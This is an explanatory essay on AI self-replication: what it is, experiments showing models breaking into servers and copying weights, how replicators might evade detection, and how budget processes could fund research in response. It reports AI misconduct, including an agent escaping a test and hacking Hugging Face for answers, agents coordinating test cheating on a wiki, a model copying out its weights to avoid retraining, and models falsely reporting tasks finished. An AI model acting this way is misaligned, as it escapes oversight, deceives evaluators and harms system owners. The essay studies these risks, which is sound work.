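# Would an AI system copying itself across the internet unlock public research money?

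## What AI replication is and how an event becomes a budget line

An AI system replicates when it installs a working copy of itself on another computer without a person carrying out the steps. In a hypothetical case, a language model works as an agent, meaning that software around it lets it run commands, open accounts and move files. It rents a server with a stolen card number, installs a copy of itself there and starts the copy. The copy hijacks a second server and does the same. Some weeks later, a hosting company finds the copies, newspapers report them, and a legislature meets to decide whether to spend public money in response. Whether this would lead to new money for research depends as much on budget law as on the software.

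### What counts as a replicator

A replicator is an AI system of the kind just described. *RepliBench* is a set of tests from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that examines advanced models and funds safety research. It splits replication into four abilities. The system must obtain the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It must deploy itself on a new machine and find the money or computing power to run there. Finally, it must persist, which means keeping its access and staying out of human control for long periods. UK AISI treats failure on these tasks as a sign that a model probably cannot replicate, but it does not treat success on each task separately as proof that a model can complete the whole process.

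A weight-based replicator copies its own weights and runs them on the new machine. A language model cannot normally read its own weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out, so it cannot write out a copy of them. But an agent with file-system access can copy the file that holds the weights and start a new instance from it. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a post from the AI developer Anthropic, compare the result to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human input. The weights would travel as part of the malicious software, and defenders would have no central point to shut off.

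An agent-file replicator copies much less, only its instructions, memory and control software. It runs on a model hosted elsewhere, using rented or stolen access. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* describes a harmless case with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular early in 2026. The owner tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud provider and goes to bed. The agent uses her login to create a virtual server, downloads the public OpenClaw software, copies over the few text files that give it its personality (about 50 kilobytes in total), and starts the new instance. Such copying becomes a problem when the owner has stopped paying attention or the copy runs somewhere that no person controls.

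The essay generously allows 1 megabyte for the text files, compared with 1 terabyte for the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, the text files would upload in about a second, while the weights would need more than nine days. Data centers have far faster connections, but a terabyte leaving a developer's network is also easier to spot than a megabyte. The agent-file replicator depends on the company that serves the model, which can refuse its requests, though the agent can then try another company. *Personality Self-Replicators* expects this form to arrive sooner than a model that escapes with its own weights, and to do less harm, closer to that of a computer virus.

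Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot switch it off. A replicator built on such a model does not need to steal anything from a developer, which makes the first of UK AISI's four abilities trivial. Zhou and Freeman note that it would not have to transfer its weights with each copy, since it could download them again from a public hub.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an AI system copying "itself". METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI models, proposed in 2023 to study whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), METR's framework did not require a model to extract its own weights or escape its developer's control. The 2025 paper counts a success only if the system itself ends up running on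 the target machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues had open-weight models copy their own weights, but the closed commercial models in the same experiments copied an open model's weights. In Zhou and Freeman's network experiment, a very large model installed a much smaller one, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* objected that the large model had not replicated itself. The objection is right on the definition above, though the distinction may not matter to the owner of a hijacked server and almost certainly won't matter to headline writers.

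"In the wild" means on real machines whose owners have not agreed to a test. Neither Zhou and Freeman's experiment nor UK AISI's took place in the wild. Zhou and Freeman used a network of cloud machines on which they had deliberately left a port open, and UK AISI used a sealed environment with simulated banks and cloud providers.

### Break-ins, escapes and stolen weights

Press reports put several different things under the word "rogue":

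- In a break-in, an AI system gets into a computer without the owner's permission.
- In an escape, it gets out of a test environment that its developer meant to seal.
- In a weight theft, somebody copies a model's weights off the developer's servers. The thief may be a human spy, and the stolen file may sit on a disk and never run.
- In a replication, the system puts a working copy of itself on a further machine.

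Escape, break-in and replication can each happen without the others, as two episodes from July 2026 show. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, an agent powered by OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated test and reached the internet. It then broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to get the hidden answers to the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Claude didn't have to escape, because a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access. An escape or a break-in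 may be a step toward replication, but neither is replication.

Experts do not agree on "rogue" either. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agent had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought the word was fair because the behavior was so far outside what OpenAI intended, even without a malicious goal. Both descriptions fit the facts, but they suggest different remedies. A legislator who hears about a poorly contained test will probably think of rules for the company that ran it. An AI system copying itself across the internet may be no one's responsibility, which makes the case for public money stronger.

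### How public money moves

The US Congress decides on spending in two steps, authorization and appropriation, which news reports often confuse. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a guide from the research service that advises Congress, explains the difference. An authorization is a law that creates or continues an agency or program. It may name a sum, which the rules of Congress then treat as a ceiling, but it provides no money. An appropriation lets an agency commit the government to payments. If Congress responded to a self-replicating AI by authorizing $100 million for safety research, researchers would receive nothing until a second law appropriated funds. Congress can also appropriate money for something it never authorized, and the agency may spend it.

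The Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* distinguishes an appropriation, which gives an agency authority to commit money, from the payments that follow, which come faster for some activities than for others. A research grant typically pays out over several years.

The annual budget cycle makes a quick response difficult. Appropriations are mostly annual, and the authority they give generally expires on September 30, the end of the federal fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Appropriations Process*. If a hosting company discovered a replicator in March, the president would normally have already sent Congress a request for the year beginning in October, which agencies had drafted months earlier. A committee could still add a line for research, but the agency could not spend the money before October 1. It often has to wait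 longer, because when Congress misses the deadline it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running largely at the previous year's levels and usually bars them from starting new activities.

A supplemental appropriation is faster. It adds money in the middle of a fiscal year, typically for what the Congressional Research Service calls "urgent and unanticipated needs", with natural disasters and military operations as its examples. Cleaning up thousands of infected servers would fit that description well, but a five-year research program would not. Legislators do sometimes attach slower projects to an urgent bill, though.

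The quickest funding would come from money Congress has already approved, which needs no new vote. US agencies can often shift funds between projects within one account, though the appropriations committees expect to be told about larger shifts. Agencies can move money between accounts only if a law allows it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, might start a study of replicators within weeks by shifting funds. The money would come from another project, so total spending would not rise.

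Britain's finance minister, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, presents a Budget, usually once a year, that sets taxes and the overall path of spending. Separate spending reviews set each department's limits for several years at a time, and Parliament approves the sums by voting on documents called Estimates. The Treasury keeps a reserve for unexpected spending, and departments can ask for more money in Supplementary Estimates toward the end of the financial year, which starts on April 1. A British government normally controls a majority in the House of Commons, so ministers largely decide what is spent, whereas the US Congress can rewrite the president's budget request.

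### Research money and other money

Government spending on rogue AI could go to incident response, defense or research. Incident response covers finding the copies, warning the owners of the machines and cleaning up. In the United States, much of that work would fall to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Defense money protects military networks or buys tools for attacking other networks. Research money funds work on open questions, such as how to measure a model's ability to replicate or how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend (alignment research).

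Whether public money counts as research money depends on what it buys, not on which agency spends it. Defense departments fund basic science, and a testing institute spends part of its budget on routine work. The preparations that *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends are mostly operational: hosting companies should learn to detect suspicious servers, model providers to block the agents' requests, and financial firms to check identities more strictly. Only its call for new tests is clearly research. One essay's list is weak evidence of what a legislature would choose, but it suggests that the first spending after a replicator appeared would go to detection and repair, and that private companies would pay for much of it.

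### From the first copy to the research budget

Between the first copy and a research grant lie five steps:

1. Somebody sees the copies.
2. Investigators attribute them. They establish that an AI acted, which model it was, and who developed or launched it.
3. Voters and legislators find the event alarming enough for it to become a focusing event, the political scientists' term for a sudden, harmful and widely known event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda.
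4. The government answers with new money.
5. Part of the money goes to research.

The Hugging Face break-in shows that days can pass between the first two steps. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recounts that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and blamed an autonomous agent. Five days later, the developer came forward and disclosed that the agent was its own. Someone who launches a replicator might have every reason not to come forward.

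If a replication has happened, the probability that it leads to research money is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(research money) = P(seen) × P(attributed, if seen) × P(alarming, if seen and attributed) × P(new money with a share for research, if all of that)

The last factor covers steps 4 and 5 together. With numbers invented for illustration, the product is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.07, or 7 percent. The result is small even though no factor is below 40 percent. Adding 0.1 to each number gives about 14 percent, and subtracting 0.1 from each gives about 3 percent, so modest disagreements about the inputs can produce a fivefold range.

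If the new money came to $500 million and research received a tenth of it (these figures are also invented), research would gain $50 million when every step in the chain happened. With a 7 percent chance of that, the average gain per replication would be $3.5 million.

The multiplication misleads most when someone estimates each step on its own, because the steps are correlated. Suppose half of all replications are loud, with many victims and visible damage, and half are quiet. Suppose also that the four factors have probabilities of 0.95, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 for loud replications, and 0.45, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 for quiet ones. The averages are 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the same numbers used before. But a loud replication now brings research money about 36 percent of the time and a quiet one almost never, so the true average is about 18 percent, compared with 7 percent from multiplying the averages.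 The replications that somebody notices are mostly loud ones, which are also more likely to pass each later step. The correlation may reverse at the end of the chain, because severe damage makes new money more likely but also gives the cleanup a stronger claim on that money than research has.

Not every step has to happen. A legislature might act once it knows that some AI was responsible, without waiting for the name of the model. Warnings alone can also lead governments to spend money. UK AISI, a public body, built *RepliBench* and found that no model it tested had all the abilities that replication requires. The British government was therefore already paying for some research on replicators before there was one to respond to. Money that follows a replication may have been spent anyway, so the effect of the event is only the difference between what a government spends after it and what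 it would have spent in response to the warnings.

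## How AI systems could replicate and what tests have shown

In 2025, the AI Security Institute ran seven leading models through *RepliBench*, a set of 65 tasks that separately test the four stages of replication: obtaining a model, finding computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. The tasks fall into 20 families and range from opening a cloud account to building a system that directs a network of machines.

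The best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 families. The scoring is generous because it counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, a measure called pass@10. A model that succeeds in 7 percent of single attempts would succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time, since 1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52. Ten attempts are realistic for signing up to a cloud provider, where a failed attempt has few consequences, but much less realistic for stealing weights from a company that investigates after the first alarm.

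### What each stage requires

Developers keep the weights of leading commercial models on their own servers. An agent that runs on such a model can send it requests but can't normally access the weights, so it would have to get past the developer's security to steal them. One family of *RepliBench* tasks tests whether an agent can move a set of weights to another server past protections of varying strength, such as encryption. The models of 2025 struggled with the more realistic protections. An agent that runs on an open-weight model wouldn't need to steal the weights, because it could download them. An agent that paid for access to a hosted model wouldn't need to steal them either, but the provider could close its account.

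An AI system could get computing power by renting machines or taking over somebody else's. The models in UK AISI's tests had most of the skills for renting. They navigated cloud providers' websites, chose servers of the right size and handled cryptocurrency, and some persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at passing an identity check, which required them to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a forged ID. UK AISI expected scores on that task to rise substantially because image generators had improved since the tests. Identity checks may therefore be a weaker barrier now.

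A copy running on rented hardware also has to cover its rent. Large language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Air and colleagues estimate that a single data-center GPU that can run a capable small model rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month. A replicator would have to pay this rent for every new copy while competing with ordinary businesses for machines. Hijacked machines would cost it nothing, but few internet-facing servers have a suitable GPU.

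Installing a copy means moving the files, setting up the software that runs the model and checking that the new copy responds. In 2025, models had trouble installing a lasting copy from scratch. Newer models are much better at it, as the experiments below show.

Tests are weakest on the last stage, keeping the copy running. *RepliBench* measures whether a model can build tools for controlling many machines remotely, and the models it tested did poorly. But a real replicator would also face people trying to delete it, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

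Air and colleagues cite a later report in which UK AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. *RepliBench* scores its tasks separately, so a 60 percent score doesn't mean a 60 percent chance of complete replication. A system with a 60 percent chance of passing each of the four stages would pass all of them about 13 percent of the time, if the stages were independent. The scores could also be too low, because UK AISI saw some models claim to have finished tasks they had never started and others refuse to continue once they noticed that their surroundings were simulated.

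High scores on self-replication tests now matter less under developers' own rules. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI moved self-replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Anthropic once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards but removed it in 2026. The public therefore depends more on outside testers, some of them publicly funded, to learn about this ability.

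### Copying to a machine that is already open

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai were early to report complete replications. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) counts a replication as successful if a running AI system, without human help, creates a separate one that has the same functions and keeps running. The researchers built agents on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, and told them to replicate. One model succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the other in 9 of 10, according to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*. A replication sometimes took more than 30 steps. The agents often shut down programs that got in the way, and they rebooted the system to clear hardware errors.

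The Fudan group followed this up in March 2025 with *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, which tested 32 systems and found that 11 could replicate. Some of the successful models had as few as 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had assessed their own models, o3-mini and Gemini, and found minimal risk of self-replication. The Fudan researchers said they had followed the same evaluation protocol.

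However, Air and colleagues point out that the agents in the Fudan tests had direct access to the target machine from the start, so they did not have to break into it. Under that condition, one model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70 percent of the time. These results are good evidence that a mid-sized model can install a copy of itself when there are no barriers, but outside of tests there usually are some.

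### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published tests in which an agent had to break into a machine before copying a model onto it. In each run, they placed the agent on one machine and a vulnerable web application on another. They used a single prompt to name the target and tell the agent to break in, collect login details and install a full copy of a model with its control software. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments with different models, prompts and targets.

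Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6 percent). Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81 percent). Because the samples are small, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at about 2 to 18 percent for the older model and 65 to 90 percent for the newer one. They are still far apart, so chance does not explain the rise. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 succeeded in 0 of 47 runs and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36.

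The counts for each step reveal where the improvement came from:

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | New copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |

Opus 4 broke into the target every time. Its failures came afterward, in the tedious work of moving a very large file and getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine. Within nine months, that work went from an almost complete barrier to a minor one. The researchers had made the break-in easy for all three models, so the rise from 6 to 81 percent is almost no evidence of progress against well-defended machines.

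The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which were the majority for some models. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times. The largest open-weight model in the tests, from Alibaba's Qwen family, refused 77 of 124 times and succeeded in 9 of the remaining 47 runs, a success rate of 19 percent without the refusals and 7 percent with them. Excluding refusals is reasonable when estimating the risk from criminals, who can reword the request or retrain an open-weight model until it complies. The refusals should count if the concern is a model that replicates on its own initiative.

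The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen's weights, not their own. Air and colleagues included these models to estimate an upper limit for open-weight models, which are still catching up with the best commercial ones. Among the models that copied themselves, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, small enough to run on a single data-center GPU, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs.

The team then launched this smaller model once, on a machine in Canada, and did not intervene again. The model broke into a server in the United States and installed itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

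That was a single demonstration. In repeated runs with the larger Qwen model, excluding refusals, the second step of a chain succeeded 9 percent of the time and the third step 6 percent. At those rates, a copy would need an average of 11 to 17 attempts to produce one successor. Air and colleagues found that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, a copy would need roughly 6 to 17 uninterrupted hours to replace itself. The number of copies grows only if each one produces more than one successor, on average, before somebody removes it.

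It would also need that many suitable machines to attack, which is a harder condition. The targets in these tests had one simple flaw each and none of the firewalls or intrusion alarms that companies install. They also stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them, and the agent knew the target's address. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck for replication in the wild is likely finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable, which they did not test.

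### A worm on a mixed network

A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reported a test on a more varied network. The researchers, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. Each machine had a security weakness common in real companies. The researchers released an AI-driven worm on one machine, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times.

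On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them, about 62 percent of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The worm worked out its own attacks from what it found on each machine, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed set that defenders can block by repairing the flaws it uses. It also exploited three weaknesses that became public after its model's training ended, by reading the published warnings about them.

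The worm ran on an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. When it captured a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there. On weaker machines it installed only the agent software, which sent its requests to the nearest captured GPU. Because the model ran on hijacked computers, no provider could refuse to serve it.

Small models had done badly in earlier tests of this kind. Guan and colleagues think the models lacked information more than reasoning ability, and they built software to supply it. The software breaks the attack into phases, stores what the agent has learned and gives the model technical guidance when needed. The experiment therefore tested a model together with software that skilled people had designed for the task. A criminal group could build something similar, but a model acting alone would have to bring such software with it or write its own.

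Every machine on the network was vulnerable by design, so the 62 percent is not an estimate of how many of a real company's computers such a worm would capture. The worm might do better than one with a fixed set of attacks and still be unable to break into a well-maintained server. To avoid publishing a usable weapon, the researchers gave it no means of hiding and withheld parts of their method. Outsiders have had little chance to check the work, because of those missing details and because the paper was still under peer review when it appeared.

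### Television boxes instead of data centers

Both experiments relied on machines with powerful GPUs. In a post Anthropic published on October 12, 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether a replicator could run on cheap household electronics. They concluded that small models may be months away from replicating on devices such as smart ovens and unbranded Android television boxes. They based this conclusion on separate experiments on different parts of the problem.

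In one experiment, a small Qwen model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware, which ranged from hobbyist circuit boards to Google's data-center chips. Its success rate rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent when it could pass notes from one generation to the next, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the post.

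Another test used 15 real television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for a Google model with 26 billion parameters, so the researchers split the model across all 15. Tom's Hardware reports that together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. At that rate, a 400-token answer would take about 17 minutes.

The third experiment tested a simplified version of the full sequence. The researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, each with an open port. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. The imitation devices could not hold GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device it reached. No other open-weight model in the test finished the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller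 models could ask a larger one for help but did not use this option well.

The open port would make the attack unrealistically easy on most devices, because standard Android keeps this port closed behind several protections. But Centrum.cz notes that some of the cheapest television boxes ship with the port open, and that Kimwolf, a large network of hijacked devices, had already used this weakness. The open port is therefore a more realistic assumption for these boxes. Using fast cloud machines in place of real boxes is probably a more serious simplification.

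Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to double its numbers in days. Much faster growth seems unlikely on this hardware, because Centrum.cz reports that preparing the model to run on a device in Zhou and Freeman's tests took 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one. If the number of copies doubled every four days, one copy would become about 131,000 after 17 doublings, or 68 days. This assumes that vulnerable devices remain equally easy to find throughout, which is unlikely.

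They forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's level in the simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small weight-based replicators may become possible soon after. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, presented the first prediction as a forecast that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. That is a bigger claim than matching a score on imitation devices with an open port. Anthropic sells access to closed models and its warning is about open ones, which is a reason to want an independent group to repeat the tests.

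### The dispute over model size and computing power

The main technical objection, as Tom's Hardware puts it, is that the models that reliably complete the sequence are too big for cheap devices, and the models that fit on those devices cannot complete it. This objection holds for today's household electronics, but it is weaker for servers. The television boxes had 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory each, while the Qwen model that copied itself across three continents ran on a GPU with 80 gigabytes. That model had 27 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of GLM-5.2's size.

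Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports two further doubts about the Palisade experiments from Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity. He compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the outcome to look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. He also thought that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would expose the replicator. Air and colleagues concede most of the first point in their list of limitations. On the second, they reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. Some of their agents also downloaded the weights from a public website without being prompted to, which avoided copying them from machine to machine.

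A successful replicator may gain little computing power, even from a very large number of devices. Kimwolf contained more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Anthropic estimated that a fleet of similar size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, Centrum.cz reports, with a combined computing power of at most about 40 H100s, a common type of data-center GPU. Air and colleagues price two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, renting the same computing power would cost $100 to $160 an hour.

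In its answer, Anthropic accepts that the replicator would be slow but says it would be hard to remove. One phone call to the provider can cut off a customer who rents 40 GPUs, but no such call would stop copies spread across people's homes. The researchers do not claim to know which form replication will take. In passages that Cybernews quotes, they describe a slow "digital slime mold" on poorly secured devices, a model that quickly breaks into data centers, and one that cheats people out of computing credits. They recommend making devices harder to infect and preparing for replicators that never completely disappear.

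The skeptics have the stronger argument about household devices in 2026, but it is weakening as small models improve and the same abilities need less hardware each year. Model size and local computing power also do little to limit agent-file replicators, which run on a hosted model. Except on the Toronto worm's weaker machines, these experiments mostly tested the copying of weights. The form of replication that *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts will come first therefore has the least test data.

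### Who or what would start it

In all of these experiments, a researcher told the system to replicate. There is less evidence on whether a system would do so without being told. UK AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, according to Air and colleagues, even as the scores rose. Other researchers have provoked the behavior. In one 2025 study, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of servers and came under operational pressure. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition.

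METR's rogue replication threat model, published in November 2024, treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. METR's 2026 risk report covers a threat within AI companies, in which a model runs its own work on the company's computers without permission. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, the report concludes that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to operate small rogue deployments of this kind. David Rein, who looked for weaknesses from inside Anthropic, agreed and found several that a model could exploit.

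The two documents describe different situations. A rogue agent on the open internet has to get through all four stages. A model inside the company starts with the first three nearly done, because the weights, computers and software are already in place. It would still have to stay hidden from people who control every machine it uses and can switch any of them off. Its ability to start a small deployment there is weak evidence that the deployment would last, and even weaker evidence that the model could escape and run elsewhere.

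A person could also launch a replicator on purpose, in which case the model's motives wouldn't matter. Air and colleagues expect criminals and government-aligned groups to have reasons to do this. Apart from the commercial models, the models and agent software that worked in their tests are free to download, and further training can remove an open-weight model's tendency to refuse. A deliberate launch requires less of the AI than an escape does, so the first replicator in the wild will more likely be launched by a person than escape on its own. Legislators might then see it as a new kind of cybercrime rather than the runaway AI that researchers had warned about.

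### Whether it has happened

By the end of October 2026, no AI system had been publicly confirmed to have replicated in the wild. In May, O'Reilly told The Guardian that he knew of nobody who had done it with locally run language models. In October, Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reported Anthropic's caution that its experiments had not shown a rogue AI spreading across real household devices. The break-ins of July 2026 do not count as replications.

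The lack of a confirmed case does little to refute the forecasts. Zhou and Freeman's date had not yet arrived, and they expected working replicators only after it. The Palisade and Toronto experiments were less than six months old. The lack of a case is stronger evidence against a large, careless replicator than against a small one, because a large one would have left thousands of infected machines for their owners to find. A few copies of an agent's files on rented servers, with the bills paid on time, would look much like any other customer's files.

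## Whether anyone would notice

Copies of an AI system leave traces even if they resemble an ordinary customer's files. They have to run on someone's computer and reach it over someone's network, and they may spend money that its owner will miss. The computer's owner, the network's operator and the person missing money would each see a different part of the activity, and few of them would have a reason to suspect an AI.

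### Who could see a copy

Several groups are in a position to notice something:

- The developer of a hosted model keeps logs of the requests that reach its servers and of the model's replies. If a replicator runs on that model, the logs contain its plans and commands.
- A cloud provider knows who pays for a server, what identity check the customer passed and how much data the server moves. It would see a new customer running GPUs around the clock, as many honest customers do. A stolen card would give the replicator away once the cardholder disputed the charge, but the provider would probably close the account as ordinary fraud.
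- The owner of a hijacked machine could see unfamiliar programs, a busy processor and large transfers. Companies pay for software and staff to watch for these signs. The owner of a television box would notice a stuttering picture at most.
- An internet provider sees which addresses exchange data and how much, though encryption hides the content. A household device that suddenly contacts thousands of unfamiliar addresses stands out.
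- Security researchers run decoys, deliberately vulnerable computers with no legitimate users, so every visitor is suspicious. A decoy records an intruder's commands and gives outsiders their best view of how a replicator works. A replicator that only rents machines would never touch one.
- The police can seize servers and demand customer records, but they usually need somebody to complain first. Australia's federal police opened no investigation into an OpenAI agent's break-in at a government website because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

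Bystanders can notice too. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming wiki, to trade tips on cheating in their tests. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent then posted directions to a backup page. Independent researchers later counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The agents were easy to find because they wrote on public pages under revealing names. If a replicator had kept its files on private servers, the moderators would have had no pages to find.

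### What developers can search

A developer's logs are the most powerful of these sources because the developer can search them months later for something nobody noticed at the time. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Anthropic's head of safeguards told a parliamentary hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no sign that its models had broken into Australian government websites (The News International, *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*). OpenAI told the same hearing that it was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

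Developers have no such logs for a copy that runs on a hijacked machine. The machine may keep its own records, but a copy that controls it can delete them. If somebody stole the weights, the developer might see the theft but nothing that happened afterward. The developer of an open-weight model knows at most how often people downloaded the file.

OpenAI and Anthropic found the 2026 break-ins by searching records of models that ran on infrastructure they controlled. Those searches would not have found copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers, even if there were several hundred. The lack of reports about such copies is therefore much weaker evidence that none exist than the thoroughness of the searches might suggest.

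An agent-file replicator is easier for a company to see, because its model runs on a provider's servers, which receive every request. But the provider would have to distinguish those requests from those of many legitimate agents that also rent servers and copy configuration files. An agent that copies itself to the cloud unasked leaves nearly the same log as one whose owner told it to. The replicator could also move to a provider that keeps few records, or send its requests to a model on a hijacked machine, as the Toronto worm did.

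### Large models and small ones

Jamieson O'Reilly argues in Futurism that huge transfers would expose a replicator, which is a good argument about large models on well-monitored company networks. A large model also occupies a GPU that somebody bought or rents at considerable cost, and that person will probably investigate when their own work slows down.

Small models are much harder to spot. The weights of a 9-billion-parameter model, compressed to the commonly used 4 bits per parameter, take up 4.5 gigabytes, about the size of a high-definition film. A television box receives that much data on an ordinary evening. An agent-file replicator needs no GPU, and its files are smaller than most phone photos. A monitor that looks only for unusually large transfers would miss both.

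Replicators that need the least hardware are the easiest to hide. A small model may still reveal itself through clumsy behavior, such as attacking a decoy or trying the same password on thousands of devices.

### How many copies before the first detection

The number of copies at the first detection depends mainly on two quantities. The first is T, the number of days in which the copies double. The second is p, the chance that somebody notices a given copy on a given day. Starting from one copy, the number after t days is

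N = 2^(t/T)

Every copy that runs for one day adds p to the expected number of detections. Summed over all copies since the start, the running time comes to about NT / ln 2 copy-days. The expected number of detections therefore reaches one when

N ≈ ln 2 / (pT)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the copies double every three days and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being noticed per day. Then N ≈ 0.693 / (0.001 × 3) ≈ 230 copies, which the replicator reaches after nearly eight doublings, or about 24 days. Decoys alone could produce that daily chance if each copy attacked one vulnerable machine a day and one in every thousand such machines were a decoy.

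Detection is a matter of chance, so 230 copies is a typical value, and the number could go higher before anyone notices. The chance that somebody has noticed at least one copy is 63 percent at 230 copies and 95 percent at about 690, less than five days later.

A lower p changes the number of copies far more than it changes the date:

| Daily chance of noticing one copy | Copies at the first detection | Days since the first copy |
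|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23 | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 230 | 24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,300 | 34 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 23,000 | 43 |

Exponential growth makes it hard for a replicator to stay hidden for long. One that hides ten times better stays hidden only about ten days longer, but by the time somebody first sees a copy, it has ten times as many.

A replicator that grows slowly or not at all can go unnoticed for much longer. If the copies doubled every 30 days and p were 1 in 1,000, the first detection would come after about four and a half months, when there were 23 copies. Ten copies that never multiplied, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being noticed per day, would run for an average of 1,000 days before anyone noticed one.

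The first detection may reveal only one copy. In the example, an owner who wiped the infected machine would leave about 229 others running. If investigators needed nine days to work out what they had found, that number would double three times, to more than 1,800. They could find the rest faster if the copies shared something searchable, such as a payment account or a server they all contacted. On the Toronto network, traffic from a weak machine would have led investigators to the captured GPU that ran its model. Copies that each carried their own model and worked alone would leave no such trail.

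An owner might also notice a copy without recognizing it. Many owners would restart a slow machine or reinstall its software without asking what had slowed it down. If only one in ten looked closely enough to find a language model, the effective p would fall tenfold, and the replicator would typically reach 2,300 copies before anyone knew what it was.

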